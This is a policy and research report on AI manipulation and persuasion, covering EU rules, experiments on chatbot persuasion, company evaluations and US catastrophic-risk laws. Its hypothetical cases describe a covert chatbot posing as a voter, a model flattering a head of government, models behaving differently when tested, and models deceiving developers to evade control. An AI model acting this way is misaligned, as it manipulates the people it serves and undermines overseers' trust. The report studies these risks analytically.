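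Under the guidelines, a true statement can still be manipulative. This idea comes from EU consumer law, under which a trader can mislead people by how it presents accurate information. The practice only has to be likely to affect an average person's decision, and nobody has to prove that it did.

The ban exempts lawful persuasion, which the code never mentions. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Commission's description of such persuasion as presenting arguments or information in a way that appeals to reason and emotions, while explaining the system's objectives and functioning. Wiggin, another firm, lists the factors that distinguish lawful persuasion from banned manipulation, including transparency, the user's consent and whether the design undermines autonomy. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission also regards personalised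 advertising as "not inherently manipulative", as long as it avoids the banned techniques. The code, by contrast, includes personalised targeting as one of its three means of manipulation.

The ban is hard to apply to elections because it requires significant harm. The main types of harm in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic. A voter who switches parties after talking to an AI system has usually suffered none of these. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly says that automated profiling for political targeting could have a significant effect on citizens without causing significant harm.

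A national authority could argue otherwise, because the guidelines allow for wider harms to society in some cases, and for indirect and systemic effects when judging how serious a harm is. But they also require the effects on individuals to be material and significant in each case. Together with the narrow reading, this requirement makes a purely electoral case difficult to win.

### Disinformation and fraud

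The Commission generally uses "disinformation" for false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive or to make an economic or political gain, and that may cause public harm. Manipulation concerns how someone exerts influence, whether or not the content is false. An invented news story that ten people read is disinformation, but it does not manipulate a large population. A million private conversations that exploit each voter's anxieties using only accurate statistics would manipulate a large population without disinformation.

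Fraud is narrower again, since it generally requires a deception that costs the victim money or property. The third draft of the code gave large-scale fraud as an example of harmful manipulation, but the final text omits it. A scam aimed at millions of people could still meet the final text's definition.

| | Must the content be false or misleading? | Must there be harm? | Must it target many people or powerful ones? |
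| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disinformation | Yes | Possible public harm | No |
| Fraud | Yes | Usually financial loss | No |
| Article 5(1)(a) | No | Yes, significant and at least reasonably likely | No |
| Harmful manipulation in the code | No | Not as a separate condition | Yes |

### Five hard cases

The Article 5 ban almost certainly doesn't cover a political party's chatbot that carries the party's name, admits that it wants votes and uses only true facts, because this is lawful persuasion. The Act also treats such products as legitimate elsewhere, by classifying systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which means that companies can sell them after an assessment. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems give a chatbot that promotes a candidate as an example, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*. The high-risk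 rules will apply to such systems from December 2027.

Under the code, the same chatbot is strategic, targets a large population and works by persuasion, so whether it counts as harmful manipulation depends on the meaning of "distortion". It would be strange for EU law to allow a product in one chapter and treat its normal operation as a systemic risk in another, so the sensible reading is that open, accurate campaigning does not distort. That reading comes from the rest of the Act, not from the code's definition.

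The chatbot could also make the same true statements while posing as an ordinary citizen, as in the earlier concealed-operator campaign but without the falsehoods. Nothing it tells voters about the candidates is disinformation. But the model systematically gives people a false belief about who is talking to them, which fits the code's definition of deception, and they cannot reasonably detect the influence. The code covers this case more clearly than any of the others. The Article 5 ban probably does not apply, because there is no significant harm, but Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI.

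If the bot says it is an AI and hides only who is paying for it, the case is less clear. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would ask whether the secrecy helps the bot exploit some weakness in the voter. A follower of Sunstein might find nothing wrong with the conversation itself if the bot gives good reasons and the voter has time to consider them.

A health ministry's chatbot might talk to a million parents who doubt a vaccine and change many of their minds. The ministry has a strategy and a large target population, and the code has no exception for good causes. On the process reading, the chatbot distorts nothing if it answers the parents' questions with evidence, but it subverts their reasoning if it exaggerates the danger of the disease, even though their children may be healthier as a result. Such exaggeration would breach Article 5 only if it were likely to cause significant harm. Under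 the code, the benefit to the children affects only how severe the risk is, so a provider could reasonably classify the exaggeration as manipulation and still rate the risk as low.

The fourth case is a popular assistant whose answers on taxation or immigration tend to lean one way. If the lean is an accident of the training data, nobody has a strategy or is targeting anyone, so this is probably not harmful manipulation, however many people it affects. The provider might still have to consider the lean in its wider search for risks to democratic processes. If an executive ordered the lean to shift public opinion, it fits the definition, and the provider itself is the manipulator. Because the answers could be identical in both situations, an investigator would need internal documents to tell which had occurred. The investigator would also need some idea of a neutral answer to show that a lean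 exists.

The draft high-risk guidelines exclude general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards, such as a chatbot that declines to give voting advice or provides only neutral facts about an election. The European Partnership for Democracy interprets this to mean that a chatbot without such a safeguard can count as a voter advice tool, and wants the Commission to make the rule more explicit. To avoid the high-risk rules, a company may therefore decide that its model should talk about elections as little as possible.

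In a final example, a head of government consults a model every evening, and it tells her that each of her ideas is brilliant. This encourages her to order a military operation that her advisers oppose. One listener is enough because she is a high-stakes decision-maker. Whether the influence was strategic depends on why the model flattered her. Models can learn to flatter without any plan behind it, because users reward it. There would be a plan if a foreign intelligence service had tampered with the model's instructions. If the model were pursuing an aim of its own, the case would overlap with loss of control.

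She may also know that the model flatters her, in which case the influence is not hidden, though it still bypasses her judgement. The Article 5 ban might apply more easily here than to the two million voters, because it covers harm to other people and a military operation can kill them. An authority would still have to show that the flattery was more than incidental and that it appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision.

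### Telling distortion from argument

Critics can object that the definition fails to make its most important distinction, between manipulation and legitimate persuasion. Suppose a model talks to 100 people about a tax and five change their minds. They may have heard a strong argument for the first time, or the model may have frightened them. A capability tier based on opinion change would treat a model that persuades five people with good arguments as no less dangerous than one that frightens five, although the first does what a good newspaper does. The problem may grow as models improve, because a model that knows more will tend to argue better. Someone could read the arguments and separate the good from the bad, but that person would then be judging political speech.

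Defenders can reply that strategy, scale and concealment all leave evidence that doesn't depend on the merits of the message. Suppose a provider finds one customer running 40,000 invented personas, with standing instructions never to reveal who is paying. The provider can see this without forming a view on the tax. Robert Noggle's account of manipulation in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) suggests another kind of evidence. He argues that manipulators try to move people away from what the manipulators themselves regard as sound belief, desire or emotion. An operator's instruction to "make the threat sound worse than it is" would show this.

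This reply works well for the covert bot but less well for the other cases. Every national election campaign has a strategy and operates at scale, so mostly concealment is left to distinguish manipulation from ordinary campaigning, and the code's definition of manipulation does not require concealment. If it did, it would exclude the party's chatbot, but it would also exclude a system that openly wore down a lonely person's judgement over months. The model with slanted answers is harder still, since nobody can detect a slant without examining what the model says.

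These traces also do not show that the risk is specific to frontier models, which the Act requires. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, question that requirement for large-scale manipulation. Showing that it is met means measuring how well the model persuades, which raises the critics' objection again.

Companies and officials are still working out how to apply the definition. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a taskforce of signatories has discussed how to write realistic manipulation scenarios for testing, involving chatbots, apps and widely distributed AI-generated content. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) calls the wording on democratic processes abstract and asks for a list of concrete threats,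 such as vote suppression. Some entries would be easy to apply, such as a model sending people to the wrong polling station, which is wrong regardless of one's political views, but covert campaigns that tell voters only true things would be much harder to include.

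## What experiments show about AI persuasion, and how it is tested

In most experiments on AI persuasion, participants rate how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, have a text conversation with a chatbot instructed to change their view, and then rate the statement again. The researchers compare their answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of ten points means that average agreement was ten points higher than in the control group. It does not mean that ten people in a hundred changed sides, because the same average can come from everyone moving a little.

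This method shows how large a model's influence is and what produces it. Because it measures influence of any kind, it cannot show by itself that the model manipulates people in the code's sense.

### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. Models instructed to rely on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The researchers estimate that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, and people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

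In the same month, *Nature* published experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues on candidates rather than policies. More than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters by a little over two points, and that shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points.

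Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 10,417 people and found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*). Less than a year later, three of the same researchers tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than the advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

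### Whether more capable models persuade better

The AI Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, so it matters whether more capable models are more persuasive. In the *Science* experiments, each tenfold increase in training computation increased persuasion by about 1.6 points. The further training that companies give a model after its initial training mattered more. Two same-sized versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

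A provider could also cite an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. They took Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly a thirteenth of the EU's threshold.

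However, the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations. The result shows that an operator can get frontier-level persuasion without using a frontier model to write the messages, but it does not show that a small model can do this alone. Persuasion does grow as models improve, which is enough to satisfy the looser reading of the Act, though a provider could reasonably argue that it does not satisfy the strict one.

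### Facts, falsehoods and personal details

The most effective instruction in the *Science* experiments was to give people a lot of information. It beat storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and a listening technique that canvassers use. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, although personalised targeting is one of the three means of manipulation in the code. The models received each participant's initial opinion and reasons and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. An assistant with access to a year of someone's private messages would have far more information, and these experiments cannot rule out a larger effect from such an assistant.

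The information was mostly accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Raters judged 81 percent of 466,769 claims accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, they judged 62 percent of its claims accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent facts, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) points out that the chatbots were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions.

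Requiring a model to be accurate limits its persuasiveness more when the truth is mostly on one side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could both raise and lower belief in the theories. Telling a model to give only accurate information sharply reduced its power to promote them, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to do so. The accuracy requirement probably matters more here because few true facts support a conspiracy theory, while many can be used to argue about tax policy. Accurate claims can still mislead by omission, as AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) notes.

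The code treats hidden influence as especially worrying, but disclosure does little to reduce AI persuasion. In the conspiracy experiments of *Just the Facts* (2026), people warned that the AI would try to persuade them still lowered their belief by 9 points, not detectably less than people who were not warned. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it posed as a human or said it was an AI. Some education may help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a protective effect. There are good reasons to require disclosure, such as respect for the voter, but a company should not count a label as a safeguard against persuasion without testing it.

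### AI against trained persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared frontier models with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They voted on which issues to use, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

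| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

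This finding suggests a safeguard that does not require judging content, which is to limit how much a model can write in political conversations. But this would also make honest answers less informative, and an operator could avoid the limit by using another model. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of claims that were false.

In the fourth experiment, the AI's advantage extended to donations. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a control group, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour. However, Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and actions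 can be unrelated, and that the fact-heavy conversations that change opinions most are less effective at prompting political action. A company that measures only opinions may therefore miss the model or strategy that gets people to act.

### How long the effects last

In the *Science* experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, of which 5 remained after five weeks. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the effect on donations had disappeared.

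So a single conversation in spring would have little influence on an autumn election, while one in the final week could still have most of its effect on polling day. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but none of these follow-ups tested that.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All the experiments described so far paid people to sit through a political argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people were given a chatbot to use as they liked for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

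Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions normally vary), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an argument.

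The covert result depends on both how often people raised the subject and how much the chatbot changed their views when they did. A low figure could mostly mean that few people raised the subject. The result is no less useful for that, since a real campaign faces the same obstacle, but it may not hold for a subject that people ask about every day. An effect of one point is also hard to distinguish from zero with about 3,000 participants.

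*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found in experiments that ordinary answers from models that lean one way had no measurable persuasive effect, while answers from models explicitly instructed to argue a side did. An accidental lean in a popular assistant therefore looks less dangerous than a deliberate one.

### From a changed opinion to a changed election

The Oxford researcher Felix Simon argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Chen and colleagues measured this difficulty by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with a chatbot. In the campaign that offered a dollar for talking, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 wrote at least two messages. In the unpaid campaign, each conversation cost $3.68, including about five cents for the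 AI itself.

The researchers estimate from these trials that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for video advertisements. The comparison depends heavily on their assumption that advertisements keep only 1 percent of their survey effect in real life, the lowest figure any of their 12 experts gave, while chatbots keep all of theirs. With the median expert's figure of 14 percent, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than chatbots.

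Opponents also respond. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction reversed the effect of a chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory. If rival campaigns use equally good models on the same voters, their effects may largely cancel out, although this wouldn't protect people who hear only one side. A voter can also change her mind about a tax without changing her vote, because she cares about the candidates, her party and other issues too.

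Some campaigns experimented with AI text messages before the US midterms, sometimes to persuade voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is still no evidence that such persuasion works outside studies. That should lower estimates of the danger, but only somewhat, because a covert campaign that told voters true things in private conversations would leave little for outsiders to find, and nobody can rerun an election without the campaign to see what difference it made.

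### An estimate for the two million voters

The concealed operator from the earlier example talks with two million voters before a close election. Suppose that:

- in a survey, 5 in 100 would hold a changed opinion some weeks later, as in the immigration experiment;
- 14 percent of that effect survives outside a survey, the experts' median for advertisements;
- one in four people with a changed opinion also switches candidate;
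- the rival campaign does not respond.

Only the one-in-four figure has no evidence behind it. Multiplying gives:

2,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.14 × 0.25 = 3,500 voters

Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin moves by 7,000 votes rather than the 40,000 in the earlier example. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they are.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range | Change in the margin, in votes |
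| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voters who hold a conversation | 2 million | 265,000 to 2 million | 900 to 7,000 |
| Changed opinions per 100 people | 5 | 2 to 13 | 2,800 to 18,200 |
| Share of the effect that survives outside a survey | 14% | 1% to 60% | 500 to 30,000 |
| Changed opinions that switch a vote | 1 in 4 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 | 2,800 to 14,000 |

The result depends mainly on how much of the effect survives outside a survey. Experts who were asked about YouTube advertisements estimated this share at anywhere from 1 to 60 percent. As a rough check, eight weeks of ordinary use in the covert experiment produced about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation, which is within that range.

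The example also assumes the operator gets two million conversations, without accounting for how he gets them. At the response rate of the paid Meta campaign, he would have to advertise to about 226 million people, half the population of the EU. Advertising to 30 million adults would bring only the 265,000 conversations in the table. Text messages might get a higher response rate, since they reach people directly.

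A change of 7,000 votes would not have decided Poland's 2025 presidential election, which had a margin of about 370,000. In Germany's federal election that year, the party BSW fell fewer than 10,000 votes short of the 5 percent it needed for seats. Winning 3,500 voters would not have closed that gap, but winning 15,000, as the campaign would at the experts' highest figure, would have.

Someone who controls the hidden instructions of a popular assistant is in a much stronger position than this operator because the assistant already has an audience. If an assistant has 40 million users in a country and covert argument changes the opinions of one in a hundred, that is 400,000 people. Under the same one-in-four assumption, 100,000 of them would switch candidate. The true effect could be zero, but the possibility of a shift this large is a reason for regulators to worry at least as much about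 who can alter an assistant's instructions as about outside customers.

### What the companies test

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The definition sets no numerical threshold for how much beliefs or behaviour must change or how many people must be affected.

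*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by researchers at DeepMind, describes a way to test for harmful manipulation. In their experiments, 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India talked with a model about public policy, finance or health. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Using the tactics more often did not consistently make the model more successful, and results from one country or subject did not reliably hold in another.

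OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four risks in its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, but dropped it from the April 2025 version. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The new framework focused on severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which does not cover a swung election. OpenAI must still assess manipulation for the AI Office because it signed the EU code of practice.

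Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's earlier tests for rating the o1 model mainly on how persuasive people judged its messages to be, because such judgements seldom match actual changes of opinion. They note that Anthropic's 2024 test measured changes of opinion, but they found its design unclear.

In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but left it out of its commitments, saying the capability was not yet well enough understood. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI set a limit for dishonesty instead, measured with MASK, a set of questions used to check whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives otherwise. MASK can detect lying, but a model can pass it and still be very persuasive.

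Any of these tests may understate the risk if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now do so more often.

At a meeting of the code's Signatory Taskforce on 27 March 2026, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, proposed sorting risk scenarios by the context in which people are exposed to the AI. This makes sense given the estimate above, because a voter who opens a chatbot, a user of an app with a hidden sponsor and a reader of mass-produced posts differ in how often they see the material and how much attention they give it. Nearly all the experiments concern the chatbot, so a company has much less evidence about the app and the posts.

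### What benchmarks leave out

Experiments with people are slow, and developers prefer benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies in the code. Of the questions relevant to the code, an average of 61.6 percent concerned a model's tendency to invent facts and 31.2 percent its reliability. That leaves about 7 percent for everything else, including manipulation, discrimination and weapons.

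Later work has filled part of the gap. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) grouped 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks under the code's four specified systemic risks and tested 18 models. On a scale where 100 is safest, Anthropic's models scored 59.8 for manipulation, OpenAI's 55.4, xAI's 41.4 and Google's 37.4. Seven of the nine providers did worse on manipulation than on any of the other three risks.

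These scores describe how models respond to harmful requests and scenarios, not whether the responses change anyone's opinion. Given DeepMind's finding that manipulative tactics do not reliably predict success, a poor score does not show that a model would sway voters. The researchers also reworded each test item to see whether a model's behaviour stayed the same. A human rater judged that reworded manipulation items kept their original harm less often than reworded items for the other risks, so small changes of wording can apparently turn a manipulative request into an ordinary one.

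### Whether a measurable tier is feasible

The code requires a tier that the model has not yet reached, so a tier based on beating trained canvassers would not qualify for frontier models, which have already passed it. A company could instead base the tier on lasting change, such as a shift of ten points that remains a month after one conversation. If other models' effects fade at the same rate as GPT-4o's did, the *Science* results imply that the shift remaining after a month is about four to seven points today.

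Companies can afford to run such a test for large effects before every release, but they will struggle to detect the small effects that matter when an assistant has millions of users. By a common rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each group is 16 times the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the effect. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a ten-point effect takes 64 people per group, a five-point effect takes 256, and a one-point effect takes 6,400.

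A measurable tier is therefore feasible, though it would be based on persuasion measured in a survey. To connect the tier to systemic harm, a company also has to estimate exposure and the share of the effect that remains outside the survey. Experts' estimates of that share differ by a factor of 60. Field experiments like the eight-week one are the best way to narrow that range. Until more are done, two honest companies could measure the same ten-point effect and reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable.

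Evaluators can test political persuasion by AI without taking a view on who should win. They can present people with arguments for both sides of many issues and record only how much opinions change, without judging the arguments' truth or merit. They can also check whether a model will hide its sponsor, pose as a local voter or invent evidence when asked.

To find out whether a model persuaded people with good or bad information, a company has to judge the model's claims. In the *Science* experiments, an AI system rated the claims for accuracy, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect agreement). This method works for a claim about hospital waiting times, but not for judging whether an argument left out something important or exaggerated a danger. Training a model to avoid low-rated claims would also affect right-wing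 arguments more, because the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-wing positions. Supporters of those positions would have reason to ask who chose the raters.

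## What counts as a catastrophic risk in US laws and bills

US frontier AI laws mostly don't raise the question of who should judge a model's political claims, because a regulator can apply the laws' lists of harms without judging whether a model's arguments were fair. But at least one bill in Congress uses broader terms, and California's law covers some persuasion if a model's lies cost people enough money.

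### California's definition

Nearly every duty in SB 53 depends on the term "catastrophic risk". The enacted text, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces, defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It has to arise from a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

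- give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute does not define "materially contribute". In ordinary use, it means making a real difference without being the only cause. A model that gives a terrorist crucial advice has contributed, even though the terrorist still needs equipment and materials.

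Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve both a large harm and a listed cause. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the harms and causes in a single series, as if any one were enough. If a model gave a factory bad maintenance advice and 60 people died in the resulting fire, the harm would be large enough, but the law would not count it because bad advice is not a listed cause.

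The causes also differ in how much a human may be involved. Weapons assistance counts even if a human directs the model throughout, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful oversight. An attack that shut down a hospital network would probably fall outside the definition if a hacker closely supervised the model.

SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that is already public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion covers a model that repeats what any chemistry textbook contains, but it does not apply merely because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk of harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

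Apart from fraud, the only provision on deception by a model is a reporting duty. Developers must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. They have no similar duty to report a model that deceives the public.

California officials cannot easily widen the definition of catastrophic risk. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend changes to the legislature. The review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so the department can use it to suggest covering more companies but not more kinds of harm.

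### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the bill a stricter version of SB 53. It would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, a figure that also appears in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

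SB 1047 covered "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids. A cyberattack counted if a model carried it out or gave a human precise instructions for it. The bill also covered serious crimes that a model carried out with limited human oversight, including soliciting or aiding a crime, and other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

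That last category was open-ended, and a lawyer could have tried to fit a manipulated election into it, but would probably have failed. Courts usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and all of those items involved mass casualties or enormous damage. SB 53 removed the category and the separate treatment of critical infrastructure. Under SB 53, an attack on the power grid counts, like any other cyberattack, if the model acts unsupervised and the losses are large enough.

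### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that required more than disclosure. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it included a duty to put "appropriate" safeguards in place against "unreasonable" risks of disasters that kill over 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The version that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 follows California's law much more closely.

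Illinois took the same approach. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, summarises the catastrophic risks in the state's law as mass casualties or property damage through weapons assistance, autonomous attacks or a model escaping its developer's control. The law takes effect in January 2027, but large developers' duties on safety frameworks and audits begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

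GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the three laws appear to be deliberately coordinated, with California contributing transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois audits. Each state added ways to supervise companies but kept the kinds of harm covered almost unchanged. A company can largely reuse its California assessment in the other two states, but none of the three laws gives it a reason to test whether its model can manipulate voters.

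### Federal proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. It uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion and lists nearly the same causes of catastrophic risk. For weapons, it covers "assistance that is not publicly available". The crimes it lists for AI acting without human supervision again include "theft by false pretense".

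The draft leaves out two of California's limits. It requires the model to produce the harm but does not mention a material contribution, and it does not require the harm to come from a single incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also notes the second difference. Without the single-incident limit, a developer might have to add up losses from many small events. For example, if a model acting without supervision stole $200 million on each of ten unrelated occasions, the $2 billion total would exceed the federal threshold, but no single theft would reach California's.

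The June draft also had a broad incident-reporting rule. Developers would have had to report "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", even if no one was harmed. Read literally, this could include the failure of a safeguard against covert political campaigns, if the developer had such a safeguard. The rest of the draft suggests that the rule was meant for catastrophic risks, but its wording was not limited to them.

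Obernolte closed this gap when he introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. Its equivalent clause covers only harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The bill also restores the single-incident limit, the reference to material contribution and all three of California's exclusions. It goes further than California in one respect, by adding "cyber weapon" to the weapons for which a model's assistance counts. A human hacker's use of a model could therefore qualify even if the hacker supervised the model. But the bill excludes "the loss of value of equity" from property, so a fall in share prices would not count towards the billion dollars.

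The FRONTIER Act's definition would also limit the Secretary of Commerce's emergency powers. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the definition included manipulation of voters, the secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, could use that power on that basis during an election campaign. Under the July definition, the secretary would need evidence of a threatened disaster from a listed cause.

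The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have described their concerns in broader terms. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs refers to threats to "public safety, critical infrastructure, national security, and the systems we all depend on". Elections are arguably one of those systems. But the only incidents she mentions are models breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies' systems. Beyer said that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the legislative text. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a regulator could keep a model off the market because of any harm the final text allows it to consider.

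Stan reports that Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. They had published no text by mid-September. According to Semafor, Cruz said the bill aims to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", a narrower scope than that of any of the state laws.

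The clearest exception is an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. Reason (2025) reports that it would require developers of advanced models to submit information to the Energy Department for testing and approval. The bill's list of adverse AI incidents includes loss of control, weaponisation by adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure, but also significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

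The right to vote is a civil liberty, so an official could argue that mass manipulation of voters erodes it. A developer could answer that people who change their minds after a conversation are still free to vote as they like. The same wording could also support the opposite complaint, that a model erodes freedom of speech by refusing to discuss lawful opinions. The bill leaves much of the interpretation to whoever runs the evaluations.

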